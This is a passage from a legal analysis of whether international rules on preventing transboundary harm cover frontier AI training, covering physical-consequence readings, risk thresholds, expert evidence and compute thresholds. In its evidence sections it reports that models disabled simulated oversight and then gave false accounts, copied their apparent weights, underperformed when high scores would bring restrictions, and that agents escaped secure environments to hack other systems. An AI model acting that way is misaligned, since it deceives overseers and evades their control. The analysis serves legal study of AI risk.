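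The analogy between loss of control and an explosion has a different weakness, because a shell can explode in storage while a file of weights does nothing until it is run. Running it takes chips and electricity, and most kinds of harm also require a connection to other systems. The counterpart of the weapons depot is therefore a running model, particularly an agent with internet access.

Paragraph 17 seems to require that the danger come from a physical quality, as an explosion comes from the chemistry of the explosive. Even a running model is not dangerous in that way. The chips that run a dangerous agent could just as well run a harmless translation program, using electricity and getting hot in much the same way. The agent is dangerous because of the particular numbers the chips are processing. Loss of control therefore fits the part of paragraph 17 about the nature of the activity, but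 it does not clearly fit the part about physical qualities.

The argument that harm from AI is a physical consequence because all computation is physical is too broad. When an agent sends a command that opens a circuit breaker in another country, electrical and optical signals do travel from the chip to the breaker. But a newspaper is also a physical object, made of ink and paper, so by this reasoning the requirement of physical consequences would exclude almost nothing.

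A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. The circuit breaker responds automatically to the signals it receives, whereas a reader can ignore a newspaper article. In this respect, a harmful command to a machine is more like the sulphur dioxide from the Trail smelter than like a newspaper article.

An agent outside human control might also work through people, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password. A human act then comes between the agent and the harm. But the employee made no policy decision and did not decide to cause harm, so a government's duty should hardly depend on whether the agent guessed the password or obtained it by deceit. The argument that the agent itself made an intervening decision does not help a government either, because international law does not treat AI systems as persons, and the way an agent selects its actions is part of how the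 activity works.

### The same problem in the law on hacking

International lawyers faced this problem earlier with hacking, which often does serious damage without physically breaking anything. Kreuzer distinguishes three kinds of cyber operation: those that reveal secret data, those that impair or stop a system, and those that cause physical destruction. Only the third kind clearly meets Article 1's requirement that harm arise through physical consequences.

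Walton looks for law that applies to state-sponsored cyberattacks too weak to count as armed force or unlawful intervention. The main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States attributed to North Korea and which destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers. Walton argues that a state must remedy significant harm it causes across a border, even if its conduct was lawful. The link between conduct and harm has to be close but need not be physical. Walton excludes ordinary espionage because copying information does not damage the system that holds it.

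Walton's precedents include the mines that damaged British ships in the Corfu Channel off Albania, Hungarian mines that went off in Austria, and shells that a Swiss artillery unit fired into Liechtenstein by mistake in 1968. They support the claim that the rule extends beyond pollution. But mines and shells are plainly physical causes of harm, so these cases are little help in deciding whether the rule covers damage done by software alone.

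In *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), Coco and de Souza Dias go further and argue that the general duty to prevent transboundary harm, which they call the no-harm principle, is not limited to physical harm. They say it could cover lost or corrupted data, large financial losses, damaged reputations and political consequences, and they expressly include disinformation during elections and health crises. They cite Walton and Buchan's *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm* (2016) in support. They acknowledge that the Prevention Articles cover only physical consequences, but treat that limit as a choice the Commission made to keep its project manageable.

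They rely partly on the *Trail Smelter* award, in which the tribunal wrote of injurious acts in general and drew on precedents about weapons and the treatment of foreigners. They also rely on the Commission's statement that harm includes effects on human health, industry and property. That statement helps their case less than they suggest, because it describes the harm that must result, and Article 1 separately requires that the harm come through a physical consequence. They also quote Quentin-Baxter's sentence only as far as the word "nature", leaving out the words about physical uses of territory.

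In *Cyber due diligence in international law*, a longer study for Oxford University, Dias and Coco (2022) classify harm by whether it affects software, hardware, data or people. They count content-based operations as harmful, along with computer viruses and ransomware. They also maintain that cyberspace is not a separate domain and that international law is technology-neutral, so existing rules apply to computers without a new treaty. By this reasoning, the Articles could cover AI even if nobody had it in mind in 2001, but the physical requirement would still apply, because a technology-neutral rule keeps all its conditions.

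Kreuzer also cites statements by two states. In 2019 the Dutch government said explicitly that non-physical harm is relevant to the duty of prevention in cyberspace. Germany wrote in 2021 that substantial impairments of software might violate a state's sovereignty, but that is a different rule from the duty of prevention. Kreuzer admits that more such statements would be desirable, and adds that excluding non-physical harm would drastically reduce the duty's practical relevance. This is a good reason to want a wider rule, but it does not show that states have accepted one.

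The most useful precedent in Kreuzer's book is a 1927 convention that required states to operate their radio stations, as far as possible, without interfering with the radio communications of other parties. Interference stops a receiver from working properly without breaking it or injuring anyone, yet states still made a rule against it. A 1995 survey by the Commission's secretariat also drew on examples from broadcasting, and Kreuzer takes it as a sign that the Commission's project might extend to non-physical harm. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because radio waves are a physical emission and cause interference whatever message they carry.

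These authors disagree about whether harm from content, such as propaganda, should count. Kreuzer excludes it from the definition of cyber harm and doubts that anyone could write clear enough legal criteria for it. The governments that have pressed to include it are mostly the more authoritarian ones. In a 2021 submission to a UN working group, for instance, Iran wanted states to be held responsible for online platforms that disturb public order abroad. A duty to prevent AI persuasion could easily become a duty to suppress speech that a foreign government dislikes.

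This literature is of limited use for interpreting Article 1. These scholars mostly argue that customary law is wider than the Articles, so anyone who relies on that argument for AI is no longer applying the Articles' own test. They also treat the hacking as the harmful activity, so the state with the duty is usually the one whose territory the hackers use. Even if lost data counts as harm, the state that hosts the developer could still argue that the attack was somebody else's activity.

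Coco and de Souza Dias discuss another rule that deals with such attacks more directly. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Coco and de Souza Dias say such acts need not cause physical damage. Whatever "physical" means in Article 1, a government would therefore have to act if it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk that customers would use a model hosted on its territory to attack foreign hospitals. But they do not think this rule requires a state to look for such risks. It is better suited to stopping known abuse than to deciding whether a company may train a model.

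### Three readings of the requirement

Lawyers could read the physical requirement in at least three ways. On a strict reading, which follows paragraph 17 closely, the activity itself must act physically, as a smelter or an explosives store does. On an effects-based reading, the activity need only lead to physical injury or damage, even if the steps in between involve information. On a functional reading, damage to computer systems also counts, including lost data and software that no longer works. Its supporters could point out that a computer that no longer starts is useless to its owner, whether a hacker burned out its circuits or erased its disk.

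The table applies each reading to five ways AI might cause harm abroad, assuming the harm is severe enough and likely enough to meet the other criteria.

| Route to harm | Strict reading | Effects-based reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack aided by a model | No | Yes, unless the attacker's decision breaks the causal link | Same as effects-based |
| Cyberattack that cuts power | No | Yes if people or equipment suffer physically, with the same doubt about the attacker | Yes even without physical injury, with the same doubt about the attacker |
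| AI acting outside human control | Probably not | Yes if it ends in physical injury or damage | Yes, even if it only disables systems or destroys data |
| Mass persuasion | No | No, except perhaps where it leads directly to violence | Same as effects-based |
| Market crash | No | No | Only if trading or payment systems stop working |

A biological attack clearly causes physical injury, so the only doubt is whether that injury still counts as a consequence of AI training when an attacker's actions come between them. The functional reading does not help, because it widens the kinds of harm that count without changing which intervening acts are allowed. A strict reader would argue that the physical danger lies in the attacker's laboratory, and that the state where the laboratory is located has the duty to prevent the attack.

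If a cyberattack cuts the power to a city, patients on ventilators may die and industrial equipment may be ruined, and such harm is enough for the effects-based reading. A blackout that only closes factories for a week is harder to classify. One could argue that the loss of current is a physical consequence and that the factories' losses are the resulting significant harm. That argument follows the two steps of paragraph 16 and would bring many attacks on infrastructure within the effects-based reading even when nobody is hurt.

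Loss of control is the easiest route to bring within the Articles because no attacker's decision could break the causal link. The difference between the effects-based and functional readings matters most for smaller incidents. If the Anthropic model in the July 2026 test had damaged the software project it acted against, a functional reading would cover the damage to the code. An effects-based reading would cover it only if the faulty software then caused a physical accident.

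Mass persuasion doesn't count as a physical consequence even under the functional reading, because the computers involved work as they should. Persuasion that ends in physical harm is harder to classify. Suppose a model floods a country with false claims about a vaccine, and some of the people who refuse it die. An effects-based reading seems to cover these deaths, but by the same logic it would cover starvation caused by an export ban, so it needs a limit. A sensible limit would exclude harm that comes about through the ordinary choices of large numbers of people, since this is how economic and social policies usually cause harm. It would exclude the vaccine deaths but still cover a terrorist attack, and perhaps a riot that a model deliberately incited.

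Article 1 also excludes most market crashes, because a crash in which every trade goes through as ordered has no physical consequence. This applies even if a private company's trading models set off the crash. Paragraph 16 does not expressly exclude that case, since it mentions only the policies of states. Coco and de Souza Dias would count a large enough financial loss under their wider principle.

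The effects-based reading, with this limit, seems the best of the three. Article 1 requires only that the harm come through the activity's physical consequences. The requirement that the activity itself have a physical quality appears only in the Commentary, and the International Law Commission's stated aim of excluding monetary and social policy can be met without it. In its general remarks, the Commission also said that people had become better at tracing the links between an activity and its harm, including several intermediate ones, and treated this as a reason for operators to take more care. A rule that ignored deaths abroad because some of those links were digital would fit badly with that remark.

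The strict reading is still defensible. It rests on the Commission's most direct explanation of the phrase, and a government that did not want to regulate AI developers would cite it. The functional reading is harder to defend as an interpretation of the Articles, because the Commission kept the word "physical" after the Netherlands warned that it might be too narrow.

On the effects-based reading, a government could not dismiss the Articles just because a model's output is information. It would have to consider whether people abroad could die if the model escaped control. It would probably also have to consider whether the model could help an attacker use pathogens or target infrastructure, although this is less certain because the attacker would also play a part in the harm. The Articles would not require it to consider the model's effects on foreign elections or jobs.

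## How likely and how severe the harm must be

Even where AI would cause harm through physical consequences, the Prevention Articles apply only if the risk meets the threshold in Article 2(a), which includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Most of the argument about frontier AI concerns the second kind of risk, because the worst harms people fear have never happened.

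### The scale in Article 2

The International Law Commission defined risk and harm together, an idea it borrowed from a 1990 code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes that cross borders. The test is the combined effect of how probable an accident is and how much injury it would do, so the worse the harm, the less likely it has to be. The word "includes" in Article 2(a) means that the two combinations the article names are examples on a spectrum, so a moderate chance of serious harm also counts.

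The Commentary excludes activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous. It gives no numbers for "high", "low" or "very low". It also does not address a very low probability of disastrous harm, the combination most relevant to claims about human extinction.

The Commission admitted that "significant" is ambiguous and expected it to be decided case by case, mostly on the facts. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment, and it must be measurable by objective standards. Below that level, states have to tolerate their effects on one another. This threshold is fairly low. The tribunals in *Trail Smelter* and *Lake Lanoux*, a dispute between France and Spain over the diversion of water, had required "serious" consequences. An attack that closed one foreign hospital for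 a few days would probably cause significant harm.

The Commission also accepted that the answer involves a value judgement and can change over time, for instance when people come to value a resource they once ignored. A week without computers might have been a nuisance for a port in 1990 but could stop it from working today.

The Articles don't define "disastrous". The closest thing to a definition is the description of an ultrahazardous activity as one whose danger is rarely expected to materialize but could cause grave harm if it did, where "grave" means more than significant, serious or substantial. An epidemic that killed a million people would clearly be disastrous. A chemical leak that killed 300 might not be, but that makes little difference to whether the Articles apply, because they define risk as a spectrum.

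### Three invented cases

Suppose a government knew, for each of three activities, the exact chance of an accident over the activity's whole duration and the number of people an accident would kill abroad. Multiplying the two gives the expected deaths, which is the average toll if the same activity took place many times.

| Chance of the accident | Deaths abroad if it happens | Expected deaths | Do the Articles apply? |
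|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost certainly |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | Probably not, if the figure is reliable |

A 10 percent chance of 50 deaths clearly falls between the two combinations that Article 2(a) names, because 10 percent is not a high probability in the everyday sense, but 50 deaths are much worse than merely significant harm. The 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths is an example of what the Commission meant by an ultrahazardous activity.

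The one-in-a-billion case is harder. The State likely to be affected could point out that the Commentary excludes a very low probability only where the harm is merely significant. The State of origin could reply that the combined effect of probability and harm must reach a significant level, and that the Commission wanted to avoid imposing duties on "virtually any activity". The reply seems stronger, since otherwise "low" would mean any probability above zero.

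An expected toll of 0.001 deaths is not enough by itself to exclude an activity. The Commission wrote of the combined effect of probability and harm but gave no formula for it. A government might reasonably think that a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate deaths, because they could destroy the country's ability to recover. Expected deaths also depend heavily on how large a disaster someone is willing to imagine. At the same one-in-a-billion chance, the death of all eight billion people would mean eight expected deaths, which is more than in the 10 percent case. A rule based only on expected deaths would then cover almost any activity if someone could describe a way it might cause extinction.

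The estimate of one in a billion may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the analysts have made a mistake and that the true risk is 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds 0.1 expected deaths, a hundred times the official total. With a new technology, such a mistake is much more likely than 1 in 10,000, so the estimate mostly reflects how confident the analysts are.

The figure must also refer to the whole activity, which is running the model, so a company cannot make its risk look negligible by quoting the risk of a single task. If an AI agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster over a billion tasks is about 63 percent.

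### What nuclear regulators accept

Nuclear power is an accepted ultrahazardous activity, and some regulators publish numerical limits on the probability of accidents. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and that the chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. France sets a stricter limit for core damage, 1 in 100,000.

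These limits apply to plants that already have a regulator. A reactor that meets them still needs a licence and is still regarded as hazardous. An activity can therefore be ultrahazardous with an annual risk of 1 in a million, so it is hard to argue that 1 in 10,000 is too low for the Articles. If the hypothetical 1-in-10,000 risk arose over a single year, it would be a hundred times the American limit for a large release, and such a release would probably kill far fewer than a million people.

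Governments may not be able to apply the same limits to AI. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they know from decades of operation. Nobody has comparable data for a frontier model. According to Behrens and Özcan, AI companies instead tie their precautions to a loosely defined condition, and no outside body continuously checks whether they comply. The condition usually concerns what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon, which is useful evidence but does not give the probability of harm.

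Britain's approach to reactors may be easier to apply to AI because it relies less on numbers. Operators must show that reducing the risk further would be disproportionately costly. This is close to the State of origin's duty under Article 3 to minimize a risk it cannot fully prevent. But regulators apply this test only after deciding that an activity is hazardous, so it cannot help decide whether Article 2 covers AI.

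### What a properly informed observer would know

Developers, governments and critics disagree widely about the risk from AI, so it matters whose estimate counts. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 1 sets an objective test. An activity involves a risk if a properly informed observer was aware of the possible harm at the time, or should have been.

This standard prevents a state from being judged in hindsight. If a model did damage in a way that no such observer could have foreseen, the damage would not prove that the training had involved a risk. A developer also cannot escape the Articles by being careless or optimistic, since an activity can involve a risk that the people running it underestimated or did not know about. A developer's alarm does not create a risk either. Some AI companies have described their products as potentially catastrophic, but the observer would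 want to see their reasons.

It is less clear what information the observer may consider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations, notes that developers have incentives to withhold important information. If the observer knew only what was public, a company could take its model outside the Articles by hiding a worrying test result. "Properly informed" makes more sense if it includes knowing what a competent inspector would have found.

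Whether an activity involves a risk depends on what the observer knows, but a state breaches its duty of care only if its government knew or should have known of the risk. A training run could therefore come within the Articles even if the host government had a good excuse for missing the danger.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models can supply details about pathogens and laboratory instructions at an expert level. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The experts were unsure how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back.

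The probability of harm from a capability of this kind also depends on whether somebody attempts an attack, whether the model makes a difference, and whether the remaining obstacles fail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 groups a year try to start an epidemic that would kill a million people, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance that one succeeds in a given year is about 1 in 5,000. If a model raises each group's chance to 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance rises to about 1 in 500. Nearly every attempt would still fail, but the model would have added a risk of disaster well above the levels that nuclear regulators accept.

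Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Experts could not tell whether AI would help attackers more than defenders. For ordinary cyberattacks, a high probability of significant harm is enough to meet the Articles' risk threshold. The legal argument is weaker on whether that harm arises through physical consequences than on how likely it is.

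Loss of control is the most disputed harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for it: a model must be capable of undermining human control, must tend to use that ability, and must run somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Laboratory experiments have produced partial examples. Models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done, and in one study a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own weights. But models could not reliably get past identity checks to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. The report concluded that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control.

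That conclusion rests on evidence from before December 2025, which is already old. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026), reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. These incidents show that an agent can reach outside systems even when its developer thought it could not, which is part of the third condition. They do not amount to a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

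The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members from countries including the United States, China, Russia and India. In its first assessment, the panel (2026) warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to "catastrophic outcomes". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also noted that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds.

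Tests may understate these risks. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A properly informed observer would know this and would not treat a reassuring result as conclusive.

Expert opinion does not provide a usable probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the disagreement over loss of control in words: some experts find human extinction plausible, and others find any such catastrophe implausible. Older figures exist, but they measure different things. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also cite a 2023 paper that estimated a 0.4 percent chance of transformative artificial general intelligence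 (AI at or above the human level) by 2043. Both predate the systems of 2026. Still, even someone who accepted the 0.4 percent, and gave such AI only a 1 in 40 chance of ending in disaster, would put the overall chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000.

Governments can hardly claim to be unaware of this debate. When the UN launched the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). His statement was political and the Panel's findings are not binding, but every government has access to its assessment. The United States has had more specific knowledge. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 so that it could assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic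 to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these findings and still deny that they establish a risk of disaster. In some experiments, researchers told the model to achieve a goal "at all costs" and gave it an obvious opportunity to misbehave. The models that misbehaved usually failed in basic ways, or the researchers caught them. A real loss of control would require a model to combine several such abilities over a long time while people were trying to stop it. Some experts think AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

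The expectation about monitoring looks weaker after 2026, when OpenAI failed to notice that its agents had got into American government websites. The point about contrived experiments is still a good one. So is the related complaint that no test result could reassure anyone if a bad result is evidence of danger and a good result may only mean that the model recognized the test. A fair observer would have to say in advance what evidence would count against the risk.

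The comparison with nuclear power also helps the sceptics in one respect. Nobody disputes that a reactor core contains enough radioactive material to harm people across a border, and the only uncertainty is whether it will get out. But experts disagree about whether an AI system that could cause such harm through loss of control exists or ever will, and describing a terrible accident is not enough to make an activity ultrahazardous.

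This argument is much weaker against biological misuse. Pathogens that can kill millions exist, and so do people who would use them. It is uncertain how much a model adds to what an attacker could learn from books and websites, and whether the attacker could do the laboratory work. The developers were concerned because performance on scientific tasks had improved. Their concern therefore did not rest only on being unable to rule out the danger, which a sceptic might reasonably say does not show that the danger is real.

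Other critics point to AI's benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis, discussed by Druzin and colleagues, argues that these benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether AI threatens human existence, so regulators should learn more before regulating to prevent that threat. Castro and McLaughlin also warn that a precautionary approach would limit innovation and economic growth. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, dismissed the dangers that motivated a California bill as "speculative fiction".

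Whether an activity falls under Article 2 depends only on the probability and size of the harm, not on the benefits, even if they are enormous. The benefits become relevant later, when states consult each other under Article 10. A government can conclude that a model is well worth its risks and grant permission, as governments do with nuclear power stations, but it cannot use the benefits to argue that permission was unnecessary.

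On the evidence so far, there is a good case that biological misuse meets the threshold, because the harm could be disastrous and a properly informed observer could trace a plausible path to it. There is also a good case for the most capable hacking agents, at least where an attack on hospitals or power supplies would hurt people. The case for loss of control is less clear. Its probability is unknown, but the incidents of 2026 make it hard to call negligible. Frontier AI may belong at both ends of the scale, with fairly frequent small incidents and a remote chance of disaster. Which training runs carry these risks is a separate question.

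### Whether a non-zero risk of extinction is enough

Druzin and colleagues make a shorter argument for regulation. They claim that the probability of AI causing human extinction is unknown but generally agreed to be above zero. They argue that because extinction would be irreversible, states must act before the science is settled.

Druzin and colleagues base their argument on two legal foundations other than the threshold in Article 2. One is the precautionary principle, which in the 1992 Rio Declaration means that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Most treaties that adopt the principle concern the environment, but they argue that it now extends to health and dangerous technologies, and that it creates a duty to act as well as a justification for acting. They base the duty partly on a 2011 advisory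 opinion about seabed mining, in which an international tribunal linked precaution to due diligence and required action where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

The other foundation is the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to respond with due diligence to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if the threats never come about. In a case about islanders in Australia, it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, including a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for harm to people outside its territory.

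Both foundations are contested. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and the scholar Arie Trouwborst thought in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. Many also think precaution permits a state to regulate without obliging it to. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof, so precaution alone would not require a developer to prove that a model is safe. On the right to life, the European Court has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk, though in cases about threats to particular individuals.

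The authorities that favour the argument also require more than a non-zero risk. A threat must be reasonably foreseeable, or there must be plausible indications of it. Waste sites and reservoirs pose familiar kinds of danger, so recognising those dangers did not require speculation.

A bare non-zero risk would not satisfy Article 2 either. Some people once feared that a particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists found no credible way this could happen, though the probability might not be exactly zero. If that were enough, the physicists' government would have had to notify every country in the world. The threshold cannot be that low, because the Commission did not want to cover virtually any activity and because it relied on a properly informed observer, who needs some reason to take a danger seriously.

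Druzin and colleagues also offer the basis for a better argument. They cite the concern of many leading experts and explain how a system might come to resist its operators. Together with the incidents and test results since, such reasons can support a finding that the probability is low but real. Druzin and colleagues also answer McGinnis by noting that Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That supports a margin of safety, but somebody must still show that the catastrophe is a genuine possibility.

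Under the Prevention Articles, precaution is part of the due diligence that Article 3 requires. Article 3 generally applies only to activities that already involve a risk under Article 2, so precaution mainly affects how much a state must do rather than whether the Articles apply. The exception is the continuing duty to identify risky activities, which a state must perform before it knows whether an activity is risky. If the Articles bind a state that hosts a frontier developer and has never had anyone examine the developer's models, that state may already be in breach of this duty, even if a later examination finds nothing dangerous.

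## Deciding before training which runs are hazardous

Article 6 calls for authorization before a hazardous activity starts, so a government has to decide before training begins which runs are hazardous. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training, and users sometimes find further abilities months later.

### Deciding on incomplete knowledge

The assessment under Article 7 covers "possible" harm, so a government does not need certainty and can judge the risk partly from features it can see in advance. The International Court of Justice judged risk this way in 2015, in a dispute over a road of about 160 kilometres that Costa Rica had built, much of it close to a river belonging to Nicaragua. The Court concluded from the road's length, location and terrain that the project had carried a risk of significant harm. It held that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the road's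 effects before building, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had done significant harm.

A list of hazardous activities would have made such decisions simpler. During the drafting, some proposed adding one as an annex that states could later extend or shorten. The International Law Commission rejected the idea because it expected any list to leave things out and to become outdated as technology changed, and because it thought the four criteria in Article 1 made the scope clear enough. States can still name particular activities in their own laws or in agreements with their neighbours.

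A rule that a training run is hazardous above a certain number of operations is a very short list of this kind. It can help a government apply the Articles, but they can also cover runs below the threshold. If a run just below it carried a real risk of disaster and the government should have known, the threshold would be no defence, just as the gaps in Britain's laws were no defence in the *Alabama* case.

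The Commission relied instead on a State's duty, described in its commentary on Article 6, to find out whether activities with a possible risk are taking place on its territory. The State need not demand a risk assessment from everyone. In its commentary on Article 7, the Commission suggests using general characteristics as signs of possible risk, such as the source of energy, closeness to a border, the use of listed substances, or an activity's appearance in another treaty's list. Closeness to a border is of little use as a sign for a model that people reach through the internet, and no such treaty lists AI training, so a government has to find signs that suit AI.

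The first decision can also be revised. An earlier Commission text extended prevention to risks that "arise, or are appreciated as arising, at some later stage". The 2001 Articles keep this idea, as the reservoir example shows. Article 6 requires authorization for major changes, and the Commission's examples include the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. A developer that added a powerful new reinforcement learning method halfway through a run would probably be making such a change.

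An unexpected jump in ability is a harder case because nobody planned a change. But once the developer's tests reveal the jump, continuing the run is itself an activity involving risk and needs authorization, even though the run has already begun. The Articles thus allow a government to classify a run on the best evidence available beforehand and correct the decision later, though the correction may come after the harm.

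### What training compute measures

Governments use training compute more than any other sign that a run may be hazardous. A common rule of thumb estimates pre-training compute by multiplying six operations by the number of adjustable numbers in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model that uses 300 billion of these numbers for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Doubling both the model and the text quadruples this to about 1.1 × 10²⁶.

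Compute has practical advantages as a sign of hazard. The developer has to plan it before the run to reserve the chips, and an inspector can check it roughly against the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity they used. It is also somewhat related to ability, because bigger models trained on more text have generally been better at predicting text and at many other tasks.

The two usual compute thresholds date from late 2023. European lawmakers chose 10²⁵ operations when outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold covered the few strongest models at the time. An American executive order used 10²⁶, which no known model had reached, to cover the next generation. Both are round numbers that stood for a generation of models rather than a known point at which a model becomes dangerous.

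Compute can overstate or understate how hazardous a training run is. A company might spend 10²⁶ operations on a model that only makes videos or forecasts the weather. A run with a tenth of that compute might produce a model skilled at hacking if the developer's methods are good enough, and this second kind of error grows every year.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It will fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

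*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites earlier research that found a slower rate, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving roughly every eight months. The table compares the two rates.

| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency rises sixfold a year | Operations needed if the requirement halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
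| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

Even at the slower rate, reaching the same capability takes less than 10²⁵ operations after a little over two years. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about 139 million dollars. A year later, at the faster rate, a developer could get the same capability for about 23 million dollars, and a year after that for less than 4 million, even if chip prices did not fall.

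These figures probably overstate how quickly small developers catch up. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Small developers may also not know the best methods, because the leading companies keep them secret.

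The leading companies know how much compute their training runs use, and some of their models have already fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less compute than this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that these included models that set new performance records. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Such estimates had been the main evidence that frontier models were well above 10²⁶.

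*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes later training, such as reinforcement learning. A commenter on the same page adds that the word "most" means the company's largest models may have used more compute. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed several models that a government would have wanted to examine.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, but that would cover many more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a bill that would set the line at 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026),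 he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The gap is much smaller than Sacks thought on Kaplan's figures, at least for Anthropic, because most Claude models of 2026 were less than ten times above the line, if they were above it at all. But Sacks is probably right about the longer term, because many more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations as chips become cheaper.

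The dispute is partly about the purpose of a threshold. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced developers has to rise as their runs get larger, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall as training methods improve. Article 2 refers to a level of risk, which favours the second kind. One objection to lowering the threshold is that an ability becomes less dangerous once it is common, because defenders have had time to prepare and another model with the same ability adds little. That is plausible for hacking, where companies can repair their software, but much less plausible for pathogens, since a population without a vaccine is no safer when several models can explain how to culture a virus.

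### Gains that a compute threshold misses

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model for comparatively little compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well at predicting text after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller for three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which, according to Radar Digital, were nearly identical in pre-training performance and scored 130, 133 and 140. A government can count the operations used in later training, which Anthropic's figure includes, but each of them may add much more ability than an operation used in pre-training.

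Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. The smaller model picks up much of the larger one's skill. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the small one takes 3 × 10²⁴, the small run falls below both thresholds, even though it would not have produced the same abilities without the large one. A rule could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, or classify the small model by the abilities of its source. Either approach is difficult if the large model belongs to a foreign company and the small developer obtained its outputs as an ordinary customer.

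The training total does not include the compute used to run the finished model. Suppose a model finds a way into a protected network in 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model can tell when it has succeeded, 50 attempts give it a 92 percent chance of getting in. Letting the model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect. The owner of the computers decides how much compute to use for this, possibly years after training, so an assessment made before training has to assume that users will run the model with a lot of compute.

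### Forecasts from smaller runs and earlier models

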